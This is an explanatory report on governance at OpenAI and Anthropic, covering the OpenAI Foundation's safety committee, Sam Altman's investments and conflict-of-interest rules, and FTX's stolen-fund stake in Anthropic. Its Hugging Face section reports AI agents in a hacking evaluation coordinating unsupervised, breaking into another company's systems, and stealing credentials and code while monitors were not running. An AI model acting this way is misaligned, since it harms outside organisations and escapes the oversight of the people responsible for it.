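All six also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so by this count only three of its nine directors have no such tie. Some of these ties are more serious than others. A large bank that buys OpenAI's software has little to lose if a new model arrives three months late, while a startup that builds its product on OpenAI's models could lose a lot. But the company's board judges its members' independence itself, by a standard it has not published, so a majority of directors with ties can decide that those ties do not matter.

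### The largest American charity and its staff

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $167 billion in assets, more than any other charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total was $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group shares and rights to a further $26.8 billion, presumably the warrant.

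The OpenAI Foundation's grants are growing from a very low base. The nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when most of the work moved to the for-profit company, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It gave $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without giving a timeline, and in March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

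A billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of $167 billion. *Not For Private Gain* compares this with the 5 percent that a private foundation would have to spend each year, or more than $8 billion. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in shares with no public market, and hiring people who can give away billions of dollars sensibly takes time. The low figure is harder to defend if OpenAI's leaders are right that AGI is close, because money for preparing society would then be most useful soon.

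The Foundation announced its first senior appointments in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists Jacob Trefethen for life sciences, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience, former OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju for civil society, and two people for finance and operations. None of them has the job of supervising OpenAI Group. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff working for the SSC.

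The SSC's members are part-time directors. In November 2025 it had four, Kolter and three people who also sat on the company's board, to oversee a company with thousands of employees. They could have had more help, because the memorandum requires the company to supply, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so he was not necessarily denying the Foundation's duty to oversee, but his description fits the Foundation's hiring pattern.

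Grants can also create a conflict of interest. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships with company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid to join, the Foundation's contribution saved the company's investors money and left the Foundation less to spend on charity.

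### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC has a practical effect is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that on two occasions the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many others it asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

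He testified under oath, and the delays he reported are evidence that the committee does not simply approve whatever it receives. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what the risks were. The SSC already had these powers in September 2024, so some of the delays may predate the recapitalisation. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee's requests have been easy to grant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee would stop a launch worth billions of dollars when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

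### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed were isolated environments. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied several of its private code repositories.

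Not For Private Gain's review describes several earlier decisions. Agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these evaluations. The company took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack.

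The SSC is best known for its power to halt a release, but that power was no help here because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee's written authority also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which includes internal testing. It could have set conditions for the tests if it had known about the warning signs, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. After the attack, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation.

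The incident shows serious monitoring failures, but it is weaker evidence that financial interests caused them. Engineers can misjudge a risk without thinking about revenue. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no foundation controls either company. Still, a tight development schedule could have influenced the decision to resume testing three days after the server crashed. A committee with its own staff would have had a better chance of hearing about the crash and asking why the tests had to restart so soon.

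OpenAI has since made some sacrifices for safety. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI has not made clear whether the SSC required any of this. If the company's executives chose these measures themselves, the measures are evidence of good sense after a scare, but not much evidence about foundation control.

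OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. As of September 2026, it was still using the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release. The document therefore did not mention the split between the Foundation and OpenAI Group or the SSC's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had promised to specify safeguards for "critical" capabilities before any model reached them, but it classified its Astra model as "critical" for hacking before specifying those safeguards.

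### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", in effect accusing OpenAI of what the mission-only rule forbids.

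Bonta's complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on the mission-only rule. The state could also bring these claims against a company that had never been a charity. Both let Bonta argue from what OpenAI did and told the public. To enforce the mission-only rule, he would have had to prove what the directors were thinking about. As a result, no court has yet interpreted the 2025 agreements.

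According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would presumably come out of charitable funds, so the public the charity exists to benefit would bear part of the cost.

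In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet, but the attorney general has shown that he will take OpenAI to court, which campaigners had doubted. In May, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had asked him to revisit the 2025 deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial.

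### The missing mission report

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report "at least annually" that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and apparently still had not by early December, more than 13 months after the agreement. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year, though that would be a generous reading of the requirement.

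The report matters because outsiders can check few of the commitments. Not For Private Gain rated 20 of them in September and found OpenAI compliant with five, including the Foundation's possession of the Class N shares and the SSC's authority to delay models. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three: the mission-only rule, the independence of the company's board, and the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation. It rated the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

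These reviewers gave OpenAI credit for the SSC's delays and for several of the Foundation's appointments, even though they had campaigned against the restructuring. Their ratings of "presumed compliant" are best read as a lack of information, since the SSC's contract with the company, the conflict-of-interest policy and the full description of the committee's authority are unpublished.

### Whether control would survive a stock listing

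OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026 and plans to list in 2027 but has not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N shares keep their powers as long as the Foundation holds them, and the company cannot weaken those powers without the Foundation's written consent. Selling ordinary shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's share of the profits, as earlier funding rounds may already have done. If all $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 to about 22.3 percent.

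The greater risk is that the Foundation might agree to give up some of its powers. New investors could demand changes, as the late-2024 investors did, and nine of the 11 people who would decide for the Foundation are also directors of the company seeking the listing. California's attorney general would have 21 days' notice, enough time to object or go to court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto.

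The SSC's approval right has less protection than the Class N shares because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Their boards, which have nearly the same members, could amend that contract. They would have to send any material amendment promptly to the attorney general and notify him in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights would continue after a listing.

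Preparing for the listing is already affecting OpenAI's priorities. NTV reports that the company ended November about 20 percent below its internal revenue target for the quarter. In early December Brockman told staff that OpenAI would face closer scrutiny of its business results as a public company. He also said that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, which is less time than safety research often takes.

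A stock market listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue to enforce the mission, because Delaware's $2 million ownership threshold for such suits would then apply. They might try to enforce the mission-only rule too, since it is in OpenAI Group's charter.

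## Sam Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy

Sam Altman holds no shares in OpenAI directly. His fortune, which Forbes put at about $4 billion in May 2026, comes from stakes in other technology companies, several of which do business with OpenAI. OpenAI's 2019 voting rule applied only to stakes in OpenAI itself.

### The list shown in court

On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) puts their combined value at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The three largest stakes alone total almost $2.6 billion.

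| Company | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | $1.7 billion | Gave OpenAI rights to buy future power |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Processes payments for ChatGPT |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Worked with OpenAI on a model that designs proteins |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Sells OpenAI computing |
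| Reddit (social media) | None; he had sold his shares | Licenses its content to OpenAI |
| Software Applications (Mac software) | Not reported | OpenAI bought the company in October 2025 |
| Formation Bio, formerly Trialspark (drug development) | Not reported | Built drug-development software with OpenAI |
| Humane (AI devices) | Not reported | Used OpenAI's models in its wearable device |
| Lattice, legally named Degree (personnel software) | Not reported | Not reported |

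OpenAI might well have chosen Stripe, a leading payments company, under any chief executive. Helion has no revenue and has not yet sold any power, so a promise from OpenAI is worth far more to Helion than to Stripe.

Altman built much of this portfolio while he ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he uses to invest further, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. Borrowing against the shares gives him another reason to care about their valuations. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024. A 1 percent rise in the value of his Helion stake would be worth about $17 million, more than 250 times that amount.

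### The Startup Fund and the old board

The OpenAI Startup Fund, announced in 2021, invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. Altman personally owned the entity that controlled the fund, which OpenAI did not own. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had not told the board about his ownership, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

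OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that Altman had no money or other financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership in spring 2024. If OpenAI was right, he made no profit from the fund, but as owner he still had legal control over which startups received money under OpenAI's name. The directors could not judge whether this control mattered unless they knew about it.

Altman was also raising money for his own venture firm, Hydrazine. Fortune (2023) found that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested in a Hydrazine fund, in OpenAI directly and in OpenAI's venture fund. An investor who wants access to OpenAI has a reason to back its chief executive's private firm. Michigan cited a longstanding relationship with Altman, and nothing shows that it invested in Hydrazine to gain access to OpenAI.

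Mint reports that some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they knew too little about his startups to tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The other safeguards against insider deals all depend on directors having that information.

### How a board should approve an insider's deal

A careful board would take five steps before it approved a deal with a company its chief executive partly owned:

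1. The chief executive discloses what he owns, what he could gain and what part he has played in the proposal.
2. He stays out of the negotiations as well as the vote.
3. Directors with no stake in the other company, and no close tie to him, make the decision.
4. They compare the price with what unconnected parties have paid, or obtain an independent valuation.
5. They write down their reasons at the time.

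Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, one of two American laws that encourage parts of this procedure, taxes insiders who receive more from a public charity than they give in return. It covers anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, and it includes benefits that pass through a company the charity controls. The law probably applies to OpenAI Group's deals, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board. The insider owes 25 percent of the excess, and another 200 percent if he fails to correct it in time. A manager who knowingly approves such a deal can owe 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000.

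Under the regulations, the tax authority presumes a price is reasonable if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on comparable prices and promptly recorded their reasons. It can still challenge the price with its own evidence.

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects directors and officers from damages and court orders over an insider deal if the deal meets one of three conditions. A 2025 amendment strengthened this protection. The first condition is that a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Those facts include any part the insider played in starting or negotiating the deal. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it. The second condition is that disinterested shareholders vote for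 the deal, and the third is that it is proven fair.

Delaware therefore lets an insider negotiate a deal with his own company, as long as the directors who approve it know he did. The board also does not have to look at comparable prices or put its reasons in writing, although skipping both would make it harder to show that it had taken care. OpenAI's business became a corporation only in October 2025, so section 144 applies to its later contract with Cerebras but not directly to the agreements its earlier company made with Reddit and Helion in 2024.

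### Helion

Altman has backed Helion for more than a decade. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. According to GeekWire, he confirmed at the trial that he owned roughly a third of the company. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed their first agreement on future energy in 2024.

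In early 2026 Helion was running short of cash and had missed its target of producing more electricity than its test machine consumed in 2024. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, half of a planned $1 billion funding round. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its valuation of $5.4 billion in January 2025. OpenAI refused. Checked against the five steps, the public record has large gaps:

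| Step | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Altman's chairmanship and his $375 million investment were public | Whether OpenAI's directors knew how much the new valuation would add to his wealth |
| Recusal | Altman proposed the investment himself; Helion said he recused himself from a potential deal | When he stepped back, and who took over |
| Disinterested decision | OpenAI said no | Whether the directors, a committee or executives decided |
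| Price comparison | Staff who considered the request doubted the technology | Whether anyone obtained an independent valuation |
| Written reasons | OpenAI has published none | Whether it recorded any |

OpenAI would have received about 1.4 percent of Helion for $500 million at a valuation of $35 billion. After the refusal, Helion sought $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. If that was its true worth, OpenAI would have overpaid by about $286 million for a stake worth about $214 million. The Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, so it would have borne about a quarter of the loss. The lower valuation is only a rough guide, because Helion sought it after losing its largest prospective investor.

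Altman's potential gain was much larger than OpenAI's potential loss. His stake, worth about $1.65 billion at the old valuation, would have been worth about $10.7 billion at the new one, before dilution. Section 4958 would probably cover only his share of any overpayment, not the $9 billion paper gain. It treats a company itself as an insider only if insiders and their families hold more than 35 percent of the votes, and Altman's holding was apparently just below that.

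OpenAI made another agreement with Helion, for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. Helion's first commercial plant is meant to start with 50 megawatts, a thousandth of that. The agreement could be sensible for OpenAI, since a right to buy power may cost little and would be valuable if fusion works. But Helion cited the contract when it sought money from investors. If Helion were valued at $15 billion, Altman's stake would be worth almost $3 billion more than at the end of 2025, presumably in part because of the contract.

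Directors would miss this kind of benefit if they only compared prices, because OpenAI might pay a fair price, or nothing, and still make its chief executive much richer. They would also have to ask how much announcing a deal was worth to him.

The approval rules do not cover favours from OpenAI's own investors either. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion, and it did. OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's deal with Helion, so its directors had nothing to approve. But SoftBank had a reason to please Altman, who then had a reason to be grateful while he was bargaining with it for OpenAI. Thrive Capital, another large OpenAI investor, was due to lead Helion's smaller round in 2026. There is no evidence that either firm got better terms from OpenAI in return.

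### Cerebras

Cerebras makes unusually large chips that run AI models quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a contract for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported a value of more than $10 billion, citing unnamed people. Cerebras's April filing for its stock listing put the contract at more than $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company's figure is the better one. Both figures refer to the same 750 megawatts, so OpenAI's option on a further 1.25 gigawatts does not explain the difference. Either the terms changed or the early sources gave a cautious minimum.

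The contract was worth about 40 times Cerebras's revenue for 2025. Four people connected with OpenAI appeared on Cerebras's website as investors, according to Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties to semiconductor*:

- Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, had about 89,000 shares.
- Greg Brockman, its president, had about 78,000.
- Adam D'Angelo, a director, had a stake of unreported size.
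- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, also had a stake of unreported size, but he had left OpenAI in 2024.

Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving as Cerebras, Nvidia & Market Indexes Soar* valued Altman's Cerebras shares at roughly $27.6 million and Brockman's at $24 million as of the close of the company's first day of trading in May. Less than five months earlier, the court list had valued Altman's at $3.2 million.

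These sums probably had little effect on the decision, though they would be large for most people. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion (Reuters, cited in House Oversight Committee, 2026), so a bad chip contract could cost him far more than his Cerebras shares could earn. Altman has no OpenAI shares to offset his interest in Cerebras, but his Cerebras holding was less than 1 percent of his estimated wealth.

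OpenAI also had good business reasons for the deal. Cerebras gave it a warrant to buy 33.4 million non-voting shares for about $334 in total, subject to certain conditions. At the offer price of $185, the shares would be worth $6.2 billion. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), OpenAI earned part of this stake by lending Cerebras $1 billion, and another part depends on Cerebras's market value. Weinberg's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* describes a video promoting the offering in which Altman appeared. By appearing in it, he was helping both OpenAI's investment and his own.

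D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras matters because he is one of the longest-serving independent directors, who are supposed to make the decision when Altman recuses himself. OpenAI has not said whether D'Angelo also recused himself. There were enough directors without known Cerebras shares to approve the contract properly, so OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing who voted.

### Reddit

Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6 percent of Reddit in 2024, according to *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, a Wall Street Journal article copied on nhac.vn. The stake was worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public that year. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for Reddit's content, in a deal GeekWire puts at $200 million. Altman's stake gave him an indirect interest in about $15 million of that money, and he had no OpenAI shares that would lose value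 if OpenAI overpaid.

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Two years later, Altman testified that he had also taken part. According to GeekWire, he said the deal came out of mediation over threatened legal action, and the directors wanted him involved because he knew the most about the matter. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

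Altman helped to negotiate the Reddit deal, so he did not recuse himself in the ordinary sense. The process is better described as disclosure followed by independent approval, the procedure set out in section 144, and it may have been adequate. The directors knew about his shares, and a chief executive who understands a legal dispute can save the company money. Still, directors who see only the final terms cannot easily tell whether a negotiator without Reddit shares would have got a lower price.

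### Recusal by a chief executive

Altman said he did not sign the 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides." The press had reported his recusal at the time, so the claim predates the trial. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Many technology executives invest in startups, and a company that refused to deal with any firm in a portfolio as large as Altman's might lose useful suppliers.

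Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It did not cover the early decisions, which a chief executive influences most. Before recusal begins, he can decide that OpenAI needs a new source of electricity, suggest Helion and tell the board it is a good company. Altman acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing, and he did this work while he was chairman of a company trying to sell energy.

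Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, saying it was difficult to be on both boards as the companies began to explore working together on a large scale. His departure ended his duty to act for Helion but not his financial interest in it. Observer's *Sam Altman Resets OpenAI and Personal Priorities Ahead of High-Stakes IPO* (2026) reports that he also gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams that month to concentrate on capital, supply chains and data centres. His job therefore moved closer to the decisions that affect his largest known investment.

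Recusal also does little to reduce the pressure on employees who study a proposal, since they know that their chief executive made it and that he influences their careers. Mint reports that some of them avoided an internal chat channel about the Helion investment because they feared that their comments might end up in court. When employees won't write down their doubts, directors have less information to use in their decision.

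Brockman is not a neutral substitute, because he also owns a stake in Helion and a percentage of Altman's family office. Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, told Musk in an email read in court that this percentage might give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam", The American Bazaar reported. When asked at the trial whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he did not know that he would put it quite like that.

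The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it refused to invest in Helion, a deal that Altman wanted but staff had doubts about. Altman had also proposed in 2025 that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he held shares through Hydrazine, but no such purchase had followed by April 2026. However, OpenAI was cutting side projects when it refused the Helion deal, so it might have refused any rocket or fusion company.

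Recusal works reasonably well for an outside director who has shares in one possible supplier. Selling the investment would be much more reliable for a chief executive, but a third of a private fusion company is hard to sell. OpenAI could instead give the audit committee its own staff to examine deals with companies Altman has invested in, and require him to stay out of those deals from the time they are first suggested.

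Public companies usually bar their top executives from holding large stakes in other companies and pay them in the company's own shares. Shares in OpenAI would give Altman a reason to reject bad suppliers. But they would also give him a reason to put profit ahead of the mission, which the 2019 rule was meant to prevent.

### The unpublished policy and the inquiries

After Altman's return, the new board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an audit committee to review potential conflicts among directors and officers. It has not published the policy's details, and the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) says the committee's findings were never disclosed. The 2025 agreement with California requires OpenAI to have such a policy but not to publish it. Outsiders therefore don't know how large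 a stake triggers a review, or whether recusal must begin before negotiations.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed how it handled a deal. When it bought Software Applications, it announced that a fund associated with Altman had held a passive investment in that company, that two other executives had led the purchase, and that independent board committees had approved it. A similar statement about Helion would fill most of the gaps in the table.

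On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing by the responsible OpenAI officer and documents about the audit committee and conflict policies going back to 2015. Comer wrote that he wanted to ensure that charitable donations do not inflate the value of companies in which an executive has an interest. This concern about donations fits OpenAI poorly, since by 2026 its money came almost entirely from investors and customers, but the Foundation, as a shareholder, would still lose from a bad deal. *OpenAI Report Card*, published around October, listed the investigation but gave no result, and neither side appears to have announced one since.

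The same month, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before any stock listing. They argued that because Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, his interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", and that state pension funds could bear the cost of any self-dealing. The SEC declined to comment.

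Comer, a Republican, had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so politics may have influenced the timing. But two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, had earlier asked Altman about OpenAI's protections against conflicts of interest.

On 26 May, the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract. It argued that the insiders' shares triggered both OpenAI's own policy and section 5233 of the state's Corporations Code, which governs self-dealing by charities. The section 5233 claim is doubtful, because OpenAI Group signed the contract, and the Foundation that controls it is incorporated in Delaware. Bonta has not announced an investigation of the contract, and the lawsuit he filed in November was about safety.

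OpenAI's planned stock listing may reveal more than any of these inquiries. Existing SEC rules generally require a company to describe deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, along with its policy for approving them. EyesOnOpenAI warned in Fortune (2026) that the SEC had proposed to require less disclosure from companies listing at higher valuations. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

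## FTX's investment in Anthropic and money from fraud

The safeguards described so far limit what funders can gain from a company or make it do, but they do little about a funder who stole the money. Anthropic's largest early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, an exchange where people bought and stored cryptocurrencies, and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. He was a prominent member of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. His companies put about $500 million of FTX customers' money into Anthropic without the customers' consent.

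An organisation that needs money has a reason not to look too closely at its source. This is a conflict of interest even if the funder asks for nothing in return.

### The investment and its date

The investment dates to October 2021, though some sources say 2022. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), a court filing from the later sale of the shares, lists a contract with Anthropic dated 5 October 2021, with amendments in March and April 2022. The contract was a version of a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays first and receives shares later, usually in the next funding round. Unchained reports that Clifton Bay, then called Alameda Research Ventures, paid the $500 million that October. The public learned of the investment on 29 April 2022, when SiliconANGLE published *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022).

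Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the leader of its $580 million round. Two of his executives, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. Anthropic had previously raised $124 million, so FTX's $500 million was about 71 percent of its total. OpenAI had depended less on its two largest early donors, who together supplied about half of its donations.

FTX's investment initially bought 13.56 percent of Anthropic. Later funding rounds diluted the stake to about 7.8 percent by January 2024, which is why many accounts give it as 8 percent.

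In Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI and interested in safety, but that there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him nonvoting shares. Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out to be "more extreme and bad than I ever imagined", Amodei said. Hindsight may have made his early doubts seem stronger. Anthropic later sold nonvoting shares to Amazon and Google too, so the terms do not show any special distrust of Bankman-Fried. The lack of voting rights protected Anthropic after FTX failed, when the stake passed to liquidators and then to dozens of buyers, none of whom gained a vote.

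### The collapse and the conviction

Bankman-Fried and a co-founder had built secret privileges into FTX's software that let Alameda draw up to $65 billion from the exchange. Some customers who thought they were paying FTX were paying into Alameda's bank account. Alameda spent the money on investments, political donations, property and repayments to its lenders.

When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, Alameda's net assets shrank from more than $40 billion to around $10 billion, and lenders recalled some of their loans. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. FTX customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November because it could not pay them.

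A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced the money for the prosecution, testified that the money for Anthropic and several other investments "must have come from customer funds", according to DL News. By his analysis, FTX had been short of money since at least 2021, and at the worst point it held $2 billion against more than $11 billion of deposits.

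Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and would have repaid everyone in time. The appeals court upheld his conviction. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, Parker (2026) wrote for the court that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, and that any later rise in the investments' value was irrelevant. Judge Kaplan had compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case and cited the Anthropic investment, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall*.

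### The sale of the stake

FTX's liquidators tried to sell the Anthropic shares in June 2023, but the sale fell through. When they tried again in February 2024, a group of customers objected. In *Limited Objection*, Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024) argued that FTX had bought the shares with stolen deposits and that the shares therefore belonged to its customers. They quoted the liquidators' admission that FTX's ventures "were all paid for" with misappropriated funds. A lot of money depended on this, because an owner keeps any rise in an asset's value, while a creditor can claim only the amount owed. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the judge approved the sale after the two sides compromised.

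The liquidators sold the shares in two parts:

| | March 2024 | May–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 29.5 million | About 15 million |
| Price per share | $30 | $30 |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC, an Abu Dhabi state company, for $500 million | G Squared, a venture capital firm, for $135 million |

CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) identifies ATIC as wholly owned by Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. (Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers.) ATIC bought a little over a third of the stake for as much as Alameda had paid for all of it. The other buyers included Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, and the Ford Foundation. The buyers received the shares free of earlier claims.

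The two sales raised about $1.34 billion, almost 2.7 times the original investment. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, the shares would have been worth about $43.3 billion, according to Минфин's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). Sunil Kavuri, a customer who had objected, said he wished the liquidators had kept them. But the liquidators' job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year. Keeping the shares would have risked customers' money again, and a price that valued Anthropic at about $17 billion did not look low at the time.

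In October 2024 the court approved a plan to pay creditors between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion in total. Most customers were to receive at least 118 percent of what FTX owed them when it went bankrupt. The Anthropic shares brought in only 8 or 9 percent of the total, though White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, writes that they "substantially helped" to fund these repayments.

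The 118 percent figure also makes the result look better than it was, because the plan valued customers' cryptocurrency at the low prices of November 2022. A customer who had held one bitcoin, which the plan valued at about $16,900, would get about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost more than $60,000.

### Why the law treats a gift differently

American bankruptcy law lets liquidators recover certain payments that a company made in the two years before it failed, and state laws often cover a longer period. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers payments meant to defraud creditors and, regardless of intent, payments an insolvent company made without receiving "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money up to the value of what it gave in exchange.

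Anthropic had a defence up to the 2021 value of the shares it gave in return for FTX's $500 million. If they were worth only $300 million, it could have owed up to $200 million. Its good faith might also have been disputed, since a recipient who ignores clear signs of fraud can lose this defence. The red flags Amodei noticed would probably not have counted against Anthropic unless they pointed to theft or insolvency. In any case, the liquidators had little reason to sue, because undoing the deal would have meant giving up shares that sold for $1.34 billion to recover $500 million.

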